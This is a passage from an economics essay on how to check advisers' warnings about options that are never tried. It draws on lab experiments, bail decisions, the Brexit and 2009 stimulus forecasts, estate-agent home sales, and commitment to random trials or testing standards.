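The managers can check the record in the supplier's presentation but not the warning. Burdea and colleagues reproduced this mixture with 192 participants at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds. Each adviser received two cards with values from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, which happened 44 per cent of the time. The adviser reported both values to the chooser, who saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. Advisers earned a point whenever the chooser accepted. Choosers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The chooser picked which card to see in half of the sessions, and the adviser picked it in the other half.

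Advisers nearly always told the truth about good hands, but did so for only about one in five bad hands, whoever picked the card. Three of the 96 advisers never misreported. Burdea and colleagues contrast this with the honesty in Abeler's pooled data, and suggest that the conflict of interest may have weakened advisers' dislike of lying, or that they saw the task as a game in which bluffing was acceptable.

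Advisers who lied usually reported their higher card correctly and inflated the lower one modestly. With a 7 and a 2, for example, they would report the 7 and turn the 2 into a 4 or 5. When advisers chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96 per cent of the time, and they had hardly ever lied about it. Choosers in those sessions therefore rarely caught a lie, although most bad hands came with a false claim. Similarly, the warehouse supplier could open its ten years of logs and then exaggerate the rival's faults, so accurate logs would not show that the rest of its presentation was honest.

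Each extra point that the adviser claimed for the unseen card raised the chance of acceptance by five or six percentage points. Choosers had some reason to give larger claims more weight, because many liars claimed only as much as they needed. In the sessions where choosers picked the card, the published counts imply that 27 per cent of the hands reported as exactly 11, just enough to win acceptance, were good, compared with 65 per cent of those reported as 12 or more. Managers might similarly be wary of a warning that is just serious enough to make them keep the old contract, if the supplier knows how much risk they are willing to take.

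Choosers decided correctly 78 per cent of the time when they picked the card to check and 77 per cent when the adviser picked it, a difference well within chance. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Choosers who picked the card could have reached 85 per cent by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if that claim was true and at least 7, and the hand was reported as good. They checked the lower claim about a third of the time. When they found a lie, they rejected the hand 95 per cent of the time.

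At the end of every round, both players saw both cards, even if the chooser had rejected the hand. Over 30 rounds, the choosers could learn how often advisers lied about the hidden card. Managers who follow a warning against an untested alternative cannot learn this way, because they do not see how the alternative would have turned out.

### Advisers who are paid for their reputation

According to the theory of reputational advice, an expert who wants to look competent has a reason to hide a surprising finding. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this with participants who had private information about an event and reported on it. Evaluators saw the report and then the event, and judged how well informed the reporter was.

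A large fraction of the reports were truthful even when a lie would have earned a better rating. People were also more truthful when the event was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. But the version published in 2023 emphasizes that misreporting was widespread, even in conditions where everyone could have been honest in equilibrium. The findings are compatible because some people lied when they had no need to, while others accepted a worse rating for telling the truth.

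Evaluators in the experiment had trouble working out how the reporters behaved. If everyone expects a reporter to predict the more likely result whatever the evidence indicates, a correct prediction is no sign of ability. The evaluators still rewarded accuracy, and their ratings responded to it more strongly in the conditions where reporters were more likely to lie. Meloso and colleagues found that a model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for truthfulness explained the ratings well.

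This error was useful because it reduced the reporters' incentive to misreport. An expert who expects a reward for being right will follow evidence strong enough to change which result is more likely. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends that evaluators tie experts' reputations to whether their statements later prove accurate. Managers can't do this for claims about a rival's system if they never install it.

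Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, studied evaluators in that position. Their 282 participants in Rotterdam were mostly economics or business students. Some formed committees of two that decided whether to carry out a project, which was equally likely to gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member received a private hint about the project. Two thirds of members were able, meaning their hints were always right, and the others' hints were no better than a coin toss. Nobody knew who was able.

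Members could compare their hints in a private chat. Each member had a 77 per cent chance of being able if the hints agreed and a 40 per cent chance if they conflicted. The other participants, the evaluators, estimated each member's chance of being able. They saw the committee's decision but never learned whether the project was good. In some sessions they also saw how confident each member claimed to be, on a scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". The experimenters varied whether members were paid only for the project's result or also for the evaluators' ratings of them.

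When their pay depended on ratings, members claimed to be "very confident" 71 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it did not. Paying for ratings also reduced expressions of doubt from 8 per cent to 3 per cent.

Evaluators discounted claims of confidence from members whose pay depended on their rating, but did not ignore them, although in theory they should have, because anybody can make such a claim. Members who said they were "very confident" were rated about 33 points higher than those who expressed doubt when they had no stake in the rating, and about 22 points higher when they had one. Some trust was reasonable, because about half of the members with a stake still let their hints influence what they said. The average rating in these sessions was 68 per cent, which matched the share of members who were able.

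Evaluators' ratings can be correct on average even when the evaluators know little about each individual. Renes and Visser measured how much the ratings reduced uncertainty about who was able. The two hints together would have removed about 10 per cent of that uncertainty.

| What evaluators saw | Members not paid for ratings | Members paid for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and statements of confidence | 2.5% | 0.6% |
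| Decision only | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The statements helped even when members had a reason to exaggerate, but evaluators who never saw an outcome could hardly tell able members from the rest. Managers would have similar difficulty choosing between two consultants whose warnings nobody has tested.

The committees' decisions followed the theory less closely. Projects with conflicting hints lost 5 points on average, so a committee that cared only about a project's result should have rejected them. The model predicts that members paid for ratings would still approve a third of them, because approval suggests to evaluators that the members' hints agreed. Evaluators did give higher ratings after approval, but committees approved these projects about as often when ratings did not affect their pay. In the chats, some members said they disliked rejection because it guaranteed that they would earn nothing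 from the project.

The evaluators in this experiment never saw how a risky project turned out, so approving one could not embarrass anyone in front of them. The experiment therefore does not test Camara and Dupuis's prediction that experts will advise against a trial because its result could prove them wrong.

### Traders who can manipulate a decision

In a decision market, forecasters can profit from a false forecast about one option if it leads the chooser to pick the other. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports how often people do this. The experimenters recruited American participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants traded in markets on two urns and knew the contents of both. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer program designed to seek a black ball chose one urn using only the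 market prices, and trades on the other urn were cancelled.

The first experiment had 398 participants, each trading alone. For some, the computer drew from both urns or picked one at random, so they had nothing to gain by distorting a price. For others, it either always picked the urn with the higher price or was more likely to pick it.

The experimenters made manipulation as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payment in each market. In the rounds where manipulation was profitable, it earned about five times as much as honest trading on average.

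Some traders took advantage of this. In rounds where manipulation paid, the errors in the two prices added up to about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and almost 6 points more when prices influenced the choice. In rounds where manipulation did not pay, there was no such increase. Over all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 22 per cent of the time when the computer always followed the prices, and 17 per cent when it drew from both urns. Most traders evidently passed up the extra money. The experimenters say they too were tempted to trade honestly during trial runs, because traders are so used to pushing a price towards what they believe.

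When the computer chose partly at random, prices were about as distorted as when it always followed them, and it picked the worse urn 40 per cent of the time instead of 22. This tested only part of the method that Chen and colleagues propose, which also requires larger payments for options that were unlikely to be chosen.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, so that each could undo the other's manipulation. The experimenters found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader had eliminated it. But the estimated effect on price errors was a fall of 0.6 points with a standard error of 5, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 9. The second trader may have stopped the manipulation, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect like the one among people trading alone.

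Unlike these traders, who had no stake in which urn the computer chose, the warehouse supplier has a strong interest in which system the managers choose. The evidence about people with such a stake is mixed. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* cites an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, and one by Deck, Lin and Porter in which they misled the people watching the market. It also cites an earlier study in which Gimpel and Teschner observed manipulation in decision markets when traders had an outside interest in the decision.

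### A direct test of heeded warnings

None of the experiments described here tests what happens when following a warning prevents the chooser from learning whether it was true. Participants in the experiments with coloured balls and cards learned the truth after every round, while the evaluators in Rotterdam never learned it. The decision market comes closest, because the rejected urn usually produced no result, but its traders had no reputation to protect.

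An experiment could test the numerical example directly, using the same probabilities and payoffs. In each round, the computer would tell only the adviser whether the alternative is sound. The chooser would hear the adviser's claim and decide whether to try the alternative. Different groups would play under different rules for exposure, and the earlier calculations give these predictions for them.

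| When a false warning is exposed | Sound alternatives that the adviser warns against | Warnings that the chooser follows | Chooser's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | None | All | 0.6 |
| 10% of the time, whatever the chooser does | 67% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Always after a trial, 10% of the time otherwise | 67% | 91% | 0.2 |

If advisers lied more in the last group than in the second, this would suggest that they were counting on choosers not to run trials.

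The experimenters should also ask choosers in the last group what share of the warnings they followed were false. In equilibrium the answer is half, but the choosers would see only 5 per cent of those warnings exposed as false. If they took the rest to be true, they would follow every warning. Advisers would then gain by warning against every alternative, and the choosers' average gain would fall from 0.2 to 0.

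A separate group could start with a probability of 0.4 that the alternative is sound. The theory predicts that these choosers will follow every warning and never run a trial. Real people might run some trials out of curiosity or distrust, and the experiment would show whether they do so often enough to make advisers more careful.

One practical difficulty is that trials would be rare. In 30 rounds, the length of the card experiment, a chooser in the last group of the table would hear roughly 24 warnings and test only two. The experimenters could instead ask choosers before each round what they would do after each possible message, as Fréchette and colleagues did with their guesses. They could also drop the automatic loss of 10 points and let choosers decide, after seeing an adviser's record, whether to keep that adviser for the next ten rounds.

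## How warnings about untried options have been checked in real cases

To check such warnings outside the laboratory, researchers have to look for similar people, houses or countries for which the other option was chosen. They have tried this for bail decisions in New York, Britain's departure from the European Union, the 2009 American stimulus and home sales near Chicago.

In all four cases, someone stood to gain if others believed a claim about the option not taken, but a wrong claim may still have been an honest mistake.

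### Defendants whom judges keep in jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. If the prosecutor warns that the defendant won't come back to court and the judge agrees, the defendant stays in jail and can't show that he would have come back. Judges release many other defendants, so release is untested only for this one.

*The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty. In machine learning, a *label* is the recorded outcome that a program is trained to predict. Here the label is whether the defendant returned to court, and it exists only for defendants whom a judge released.

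Researchers can't assume that released defendants are like the rest. Suppose two men have identical files, but only one has brought his family and employer to the hearing. The judge releases only him, and he returns to court. A program trained on the files and outcomes will predict that men with such files return, so it may underestimate the risk that the other man won't. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull point out that this selection can bias a program's predictions and makes it harder to measure whether the program discriminates.

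Judges have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a computer's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendations protecting judges from blame if something went wrong. Camara and Dupuis's experts avoid trials for a similar reason.

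Researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The made-up figures below illustrate the method.

| Judge | Released, out of 100 defendants | Share of those released who miss court | Number who miss court |
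|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 14% | 9.8 |
| Middling | 80 | 16% | 12.8 |
| Lenient | 90 | 18% | 16.2 |

The moderately strict judge releases ten more people than the strict one, and three more people miss court. If the judges broadly agree about who is riskier, seven of the ten people whom only the strict judge would have jailed returned to court. The strict judge never learns this from their own cases, because they jail such people.

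Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from such differences to a judge who releases everybody. In the table, the share of released defendants who miss court rises by two points for every ten extra releases, so it would reach 20 per cent if a judge released all 100. Of those 20 people who would miss court, 20 − 9.8 = 10.2 would be among the 30 defendants the strict judge jailed. That is 34 per cent of the 30, so the other 66 per cent would have come back. The calculation doesn't identify which defendants would have come back, and because no judge releases everybody, it assumes that the trend continues.

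Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked whether a computer could choose whom to jail better than judges do. They used more than 750,000 cases from New York City and trained a program to predict who would miss court. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The program then hypothetically jailed the riskiest of these defendants until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method *contraction*.

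With the figures in the table, the program would start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and jail 20 of them. If ten of those 20 had missed court, 6.2 of the original 100 defendants would miss court, compared with 9.8 under the strict judge. Both would have jailed 30 people. The calculation doesn't use the unknown outcomes of the ten people the lenient judge jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues ranked the judges by leniency and divided them into fifths. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. The program could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. If it had jailed the full 6.6 points more, it would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1 per cent. Many of the extra defendants these judges jailed were therefore poor choices, even though some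 defendants were likely to miss court.

The study's best-known figures are larger. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. These figures require more assumptions, because the program would release some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate what those people would have done, and the example of the man whose family came to court shows how such estimates could be wrong.

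Contraction has a weaker version of the same problem. Lenient judges may be unusually good at noticing things that are not in the files, so the people they release might be safer than they appear from the files. Judges may also care about more than missed court dates, such as violence, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could reduce violent crime too.

Judges might jail defendants who would have returned to court either to protect their own careers or because they misjudge people. Misjudgement better explains why judges released almost half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent. More than half of those released missed court, and a judge who wanted above all to avoid visible mistakes would have jailed the riskiest defendants first.

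### Britain's 2016 referendum

Before British voters chose to leave the European Union, the government campaigned to stay, and the Treasury published two analyses of what leaving would do. The first, in April, predicted that if Britain left with a negotiated trade agreement, GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, would be 6.2 per cent lower after fifteen years than if it stayed. The second, in May, covered the two years after the vote. It predicted a year-long recession, about 500,000 more people out of work, a 12 per cent fall in the pound and, by the end of the two years, GDP 3.6 per cent lower than if Britain stayed.

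After the vote, people could compare much of the May forecast with events. The pound fell by more than 10 per cent within months, but there was no recession in the following year, and unemployment fell from 4.9 to 4.4 per cent. The Treasury had assumed that the government would begin the formal process of leaving at once and that the authorities would do nothing to soften the shock, but the government waited nine months and the Bank of England cut interest rates in August. These differences may explain part of the error, though an adviser can nearly always find some assumption that didn't hold.

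Even the two-year forecast could be checked only in part, because the figure of 3.6 per cent compared Britain with how it would have done had it voted to stay. The numerical example assumed that trying the alternative always exposes a false warning. That assumption works for a warning that a system will break down, but less well for a warning that an economy will grow a little more slowly for fifteen years.

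To estimate the long-run effect, economists have to build a Britain that stayed. One way is to take a weighted average of other countries whose economies moved like Britain's before the vote, and to see how far Britain fell behind that average afterwards. If *Y*<sub>UK</sub> is Britain's GDP, *Y*<sub>j</sub> is country *j*'s and *w*<sub>j</sub> is its weight, the estimated effect is

*Y*<sub>UK</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*Y*<sub>j</sub>,

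with each country's GDP set to 100 in the year of the vote.

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, combine country comparisons with evidence from a survey of British firms. Firms differed in how much they depended on trade with Europe, so those that Brexit hardly affected can be used to estimate how the others might have done without it. They estimate that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced GDP by 6 to 8 per cent, and both employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent. The loss built up gradually, so it is easy to miss in any one year's figures.

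Bloom and colleagues put the fall in investment at 12 to 13 per cent in one version of their paper and 12 to 18 per cent in another. The NBER, the economic research organisation that published the paper, also gives 12 to 18 per cent in its summary, *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*. The figures for GDP, employment and productivity are the same in both versions.

The result depends on which countries stand in for Britain. In a made-up example, GDP starts at 100 everywhere and rises to 112 in Britain, 130 in country A and 110 in country B. A comparison made up of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B reaches 122, which puts Britain 8.2 per cent behind. One made up of 30 per cent A and 70 per cent B reaches 116, which puts Britain 3.4 per cent behind. Before 2016, both mixtures might have matched Britain closely. The pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded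 Ukraine make the choice harder, because they hit some countries much more than others.

Comparing firms avoids some of this, since all the firms were in Britain and went through the same pandemic. But it can't detect harm that every firm suffered equally, such as investment delayed by political uncertainty.

Other economists think the loss is smaller. China Daily (2025) contrasts the 6 to 8 per cent with the 4 per cent estimated by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster. The Office's figure is a long-run loss of productivity, and it is close to the 3 to 4 per cent loss of productivity that Bloom and colleagues estimate so far. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from Bloom and colleagues' further estimate that employment is 3 to 4 per cent lower. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that Brexit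 probably did some harm but thinks these estimates are far too large.

Bloom and colleagues also compared their results with economists' forecasts from around the time of the vote. The forecasts were fairly accurate for about the first five years but underestimated the loss over a decade. There can be a loss even though the recession the Treasury predicted never came, because an economy can grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been.

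The government had a clear interest in making a vote to leave look dangerous, and the Treasury's short-run forecasts for growth and jobs were too pessimistic, which suited that interest. Yet an adviser who wanted to frighten voters without being caught would have exaggerated the long-run loss most, because it is the hardest to check. If Bloom and colleagues are right, by 2025 Britain had lost about as much as the Treasury predicted for 2031, or more. If the loss is nearer 4 per cent, the Treasury's long-run figure may have been too high as well. Neither result would show whether the Treasury's economists believed their forecasts.

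### The 2009 stimulus forecast

In January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama became president, his advisers Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein published a forecast of how a stimulus package of slightly more than $775 billion would affect jobs. They predicted that unemployment would peak at about 9 per cent without the package and just under 8 per cent with it. The incoming administration wanted Congress to pass the package, so it stood to gain if people believed that doing nothing would be worse.

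Congress passed a $787 billion stimulus package in February, and unemployment then rose to about 10 per cent. A chart in the Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment* (2010) compares the actual rate with Romer and Bernstein's forecasts with and without a stimulus. The actual rate was higher than both forecasts.

Romer and Bernstein forecast that the stimulus would create three to four million jobs by the end of 2010, compared with what employment would have been without a package. If the economy would have lost five million jobs without the package but lost only two million with it, the package would have created three million jobs by their definition, even though employment fell. Opponents took falling employment as proof that the policy had failed. The House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) contrasts the forecast with the 85,000 jobs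 lost in December 2009.

The observed peak of 10 per cent is the peak there would have been without a stimulus plus the stimulus's effect on it. Both numbers are unknown, and one observation can't determine them, so several accounts fit the same figure.

| Account | Peak without the stimulus | Effect of the stimulus | Peak with the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Bernstein's forecast | 9% | −1 point | 8% |
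| The stimulus did nothing | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| It worked as forecast, in a worse recession | 11% | −1 point | 10% |
| It worked better than forecast, in a much worse recession | 12% | −2 points | 10% |
| The recession was as bad as forecast | 9% | +1 point | 10% |

Romer and Bernstein's forecast for the economy without a stimulus was right only if the stimulus destroyed jobs. Even if the stimulus had no effect, the recession was worse than they had assumed.

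By May 2009, three months after the stimulus package became law, unemployment was 9.4 per cent. This was already above the peak that Romer and Bernstein had expected without a stimulus, and the government had not yet spent most of the money. They had therefore probably underestimated the recession, but this doesn't show how much the stimulus helped later.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* used the same method as Romer and Bernstein's forecast. The method multiplies each type of spending or tax cut by an estimate of how much it adds to GDP, then converts the extra GDP into jobs, at about one million jobs for each 1 per cent. For the original package, this gave 3.7 per cent more GDP and about 3.7 million jobs by the end of 2010. Using the method again after the law passed was not an independent check on the forecast,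 because it would still have given 3.7 million jobs if the true effect on GDP had been half as large.

Two weeks before the stimulus package became law, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) objected that the forecast provided "no useful standard against which to measure results of stimulus". It also pointed out that the multipliers came from historical data, gathered in conditions very different from those of 2009.

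Comparing American states could provide a better check if some received more money than others for reasons unrelated to how badly they were doing. It would still miss effects that all the states shared. If extra spending in Ohio created jobs in Michigan, for example, the comparison would understate what the whole package did.

Romer and Bernstein had warned that their estimates were especially uncertain because the recession was unusual in its causes and severity. Forecasters who weren't trying to persuade Congress made similar mistakes. Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* reproduces a forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared for a private meeting in December 2008. The staff expected unemployment to peak at 8.2 per cent, probably assuming a stimulus of about $300 billion.

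The Economic Policy Institute, which wanted a larger package, thought unemployment would exceed 10 per cent without one. Such a forecast would have served the administration better than its own milder one, because it would have made action seem more urgent and the actual rate less embarrassing a year later. The administration's choice of the milder figure suggests an honest mistake, although it may have had other reasons to avoid a gloomier one, such as not wanting to alarm investors.

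### Estate agents selling their own homes

To tell a strategic claim from a mistaken one, a researcher needs to see how the same advisers act when they know just as much but have less reason to mislead. Researchers can't observe what the Treasury would have said before the referendum if it hadn't cared how people voted. Estate agents allow a closer test because they sometimes sell their own homes.

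Suppose a client selling a house receives an offer of $200,000, and the agent says that waiting for a better one would be risky. If the client accepts, nobody will know what the next buyer would have paid. The agent's advice may be good, but the agent also has a reason to want the sale finished. Suppose waiting would raise the price by $7,400, the client pays a 6 per cent commission, and the agent keeps a quarter of it. The client would gain $6,956 by waiting and the agent only $111, which may not be worth another week or two of showings. An agent who owns the house gets the whole benefit of a higher price.

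*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared nearly 100,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 in which the agent owned the home. After adjustment for recorded differences between the houses, agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The differences were larger where agents had a greater information advantage. This is what one would expect if agents persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

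Like the Swiss study of physicians' operations, this comparison estimates an average from what well-informed people chose for themselves. It works only if the agents' houses are otherwise like their clients', but agents may own nicer ones, a possibility Levitt and Syverson acknowledged.

Suppose a renovated kitchen adds 10 per cent to a home's price, and 50 per cent of agents' own homes have one but only 30 per cent of their clients' homes do. If the data don't record kitchen renovations, agents' own homes will seem to sell for an extra 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 2 per cent, even if agents give their clients perfect advice.

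Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, tried to fill this gap with the short descriptions in agents' listings, which often mention condition and quality that the standard data leave out. Levitt and Syverson had used 61 words and phrases; here a computer selected more than 1,000 that helped predict either a home's price or whether an agent owned it. Words that predict ownership matter because even a word that is only weakly related to price across all homes can distort the comparison if it appears mostly in agents' own listings.

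Before accounting for the descriptions, Liu and colleagues also found that agents' own homes sold for 3 to 4 per cent more in both Phoenix and Atlanta. When they accounted for them, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. Among Phoenix homes with similar locations and features, they found no significant premium in 2000–2003 or 2007–2009. In the published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) conclude that earlier researchers had mistaken the effect of missing information about the houses for agents taking advantage of their clients.

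That conclusion may go too far. Agents write the descriptions, and some mention the seller's motivation as well as the house's condition. If an agent talks a client into a quick sale and then advertises a "highly motivated" seller, the phrase will go with a lower price, and a researcher who adjusts for it will remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. Agents may also write better descriptions for their own homes, which would be a real difference in service. So 3.7 per cent is probably too high an estimate of what clients lose, but the adjusted figures could be too low.

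*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* adds evidence from data that identify the seller as well as the house and the agent. Sellers with an estate agent's licence received about 1.6 per cent ($3,200) more than other sellers. The gap was wider for sellers with training in valuing property and narrower where public records were more informative. Close relatives of licence holders received a premium of about the same size, so agents can evidently pass on whatever earns it when they care about the seller. But agents and their relatives seem to have been better at timing the market, so part of the premium may reflect when they sold rather than what agents told other clients.

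Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence about motive, because the agent's knowledge stays much the same while the reward for waiting changes. But none of these researchers heard what agents told their clients, and an agent who never gives a misleading warning but works less hard on a client's sale would produce a similar gap in prices. Advice to accept an early offer may also be right for clients who need to move by a certain date, even if it costs them 2 per cent.

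If the warehouse managers' supplier also advises companies that will never buy its software, the managers could similarly check whether it gives those companies the same warning about the rival's system.

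## Trials, rival advisers and the burden of proof

Researchers who check old warnings have to rely on whatever comparisons they can find. A decision-maker can arrange a better check by promising, before asking for advice, to try some of the alternatives the adviser warns against.

### Promising to test some warnings

In the numerical example, suppose again that the chance of exposing a false warning is 10 per cent if the chooser follows it and 100 per cent in a trial. The chooser now promises to try the alternative after a share *t* (the *trial rate*) of all warnings, chosen at random.

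As before, an adviser who gives a false warning gains 1 on average if the chooser follows it and loses 10 if the chooser runs a trial. A false warning is therefore worth

(1 − *t*) × 1 − *t* × 10 = 1 − 11*t*.

This falls to zero when *t* is 1/11. If the adviser tells the truth when indifferent, they will then warn only against unsound alternatives. The chooser gains 1 from every sound alternative and loses 1 on one in eleven of the unsound ones:

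0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.56.

A chooser who doesn't want to depend on the adviser's indifference can test one warning in ten. An adviser who lies then loses 0.1 on average, and the chooser still gets 0.56.

Without a promise, the chooser also tested one warning in eleven but got only 0.2. The table compares the two cases over 110 decisions.

| | No promise | Promise to test one warning in eleven |
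|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 88 | 44 |
| False warnings | 44 | 0 |
| Trials after a warning | 8 | 4 |
| Sound alternatives tried | 26 | 66 |
| Chooser's total gain | 22 | 62 |
| Adviser's total gain | 80 | 80 |

The adviser does equally well with or without the promise, because lying brought no net gain. A chooser who starts out more doubtful, giving the alternative a 0.4 probability of being sound, also benefits. Without the promise, this chooser follows every warning and gets 0. With it, they get 0.4 − 0.6/11, or about 0.35.

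The promise to run trials is hard to keep. When half of all warnings were false, the chooser lost nothing on average by running a trial. Once the adviser is honest, every warning is true and every trial loses 1, so a chooser who has just heard a warning would rather skip the trial. An adviser who expects that will start lying again. A chooser who keeps the promise will see four failed trials and no exposed lies, and somebody will probably suggest ending the trials to save money.

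Lenders have run trials of this kind. When a loan officer turns down an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that rejected half of its new applicants. Its senior managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval.

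The extra loans seem to have made money, though much less than ordinary ones, and the estimated profit depends on assumptions about costs and risk. Over the next six to twelve months, applicants the computer had selected for approval were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry than those it had not selected, but they also reported more stress.

Management had told the officers to follow the computer every time, but their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, and they approved only 53 per cent of the applicants it selected. If the chooser in the numerical example had equally reluctant staff, the chooser would have to order trials after 17 per cent of warnings for one warning in eleven to lead to a trial. The officers may also have refused the applicants they trusted least, in which case the results overstate how well the refused applicants would have done. Nobody tested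 the officers' judgement of the hopeless cases.

*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that used a statistical model to separate marginal applicants from clearly good and clearly bad ones, and approved the marginal ones with a probability set in advance.

### Options that nobody can try a little

An adviser can see whether a lender keeps its promise because the lender makes such decisions all the time, whereas the warehouse managers choose a system once in ten years. The managers could still draw one of eleven numbered balls after a warning, but the supplier may doubt that they would install a system they have just heard will fail. Payment schemes that rely on random choice have the same weakness. The managers might have to let an outsider run the draw and sign a contract that makes it expensive to ignore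 the result.

A pilot in a single warehouse is easier to promise, but it may not deter a lie. The supplier keeps the rest of the contract during the pilot, so a false warning still gains it about 2. The supplier can also explain away a successful pilot by saying that the danger appears only when all the warehouses are connected. Suppose a pilot exposes a false warning 30 per cent of the time. Lying is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 when the managers run a pilot and 1 when they don't, so they would have to run one after half of all warnings to remove the gain from lying. If a pilot exposes 20 per cent of false warnings or fewer, running one after every warning still won't make lying unprofitable.

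The supplier would sometimes be right about the larger scale. Suppose that 70 per cent of unsound systems work perfectly in one warehouse and fail only when they run everywhere. A successful pilot then lowers the chance that the system is unsound from 40 per cent to 32 per cent, which is only slightly reassuring.

The proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is an extreme case. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who points out that doctors can test a vaccine on one person without endangering everyone else. Nobody can close off part of the atmosphere, so he thinks the first real test would have to cover the whole planet. It would probably have to last a decade or more. Engineers could test the spraying equipment on a small scale, but a small release would hardly show how a large one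 would affect rainfall. Climate scientists disagree about how much they could learn from a test of intermediate scale.

For an option like this, promising to ignore one warning in eleven would be reckless if the warnings might be true. The chooser has to find out as much as possible without trying the option, so it matters who does the research.

### Who decides when to stop testing

An adviser with an interest in the result may block research, for example by refusing a tester access to equipment, or may pay for it and stop it at a convenient moment. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a party that pays for research to persuade an evaluator. The party can't hide or falsify results, but it can decide when to stop. In the paper's main application, a drug company wants a regulator to approve a drug.

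The warehouse supplier can do the same to keep a rival out. Suppose it pays for tests of the rival's system and publishes every result. Each result moves the managers' probability that the system is sound slightly up or down from 0.6. If testing costs almost nothing, the supplier can stop as soon as the probability falls to 0.5, where we can assume that the managers keep the old system. Otherwise it continues until the tests have practically proved that the new system is sound. The managers can't expect honest results to move their probability in either direction on average, so the chance *p* of reaching 0.5 first satisfies

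0.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.6.

This gives *p* = 0.8, so the supplier keeps the contract 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the earlier case, when it designed one severe test in advance.

Henry and Ottaviani show that as the costs of research and delay approach zero, control over when to stop the research becomes as useful as complete freedom to design the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study that freedom in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks the chance of guilt is 30 per cent, and will convict if the evidence raises it to at least 50 per cent. Suppose an investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which amounts to 60 per cent of defendants.

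The managers can protect themselves by setting a standard before the tests begin. Suppose they announce that they will install the new system unless the evidence lowers the probability that it is sound to 0.1. If the supplier keeps testing until the probability reaches either 0.1 or 1, it keeps the contract only 44 per cent of the time. The managers' expected value rises from 0.2 to about 0.56.

A very strict standard can backfire when research is expensive, because the party paying for the research may give up. Henry and Ottaviani find that an evaluator does best by committing to a more lenient standard than it would apply without the commitment. This leads to more research and benefits both sides.

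A drug company loses sales while the regulator waits for more evidence, but the warehouse supplier earns money for every month that the old system stays in place. Managers who only ask for more tests therefore help the supplier. They need to set a deadline for installing the new system if the evidence against it has not met the standard. They must again commit in advance, because if the probability stood at 0.3 on that day, they would prefer to keep the old system.

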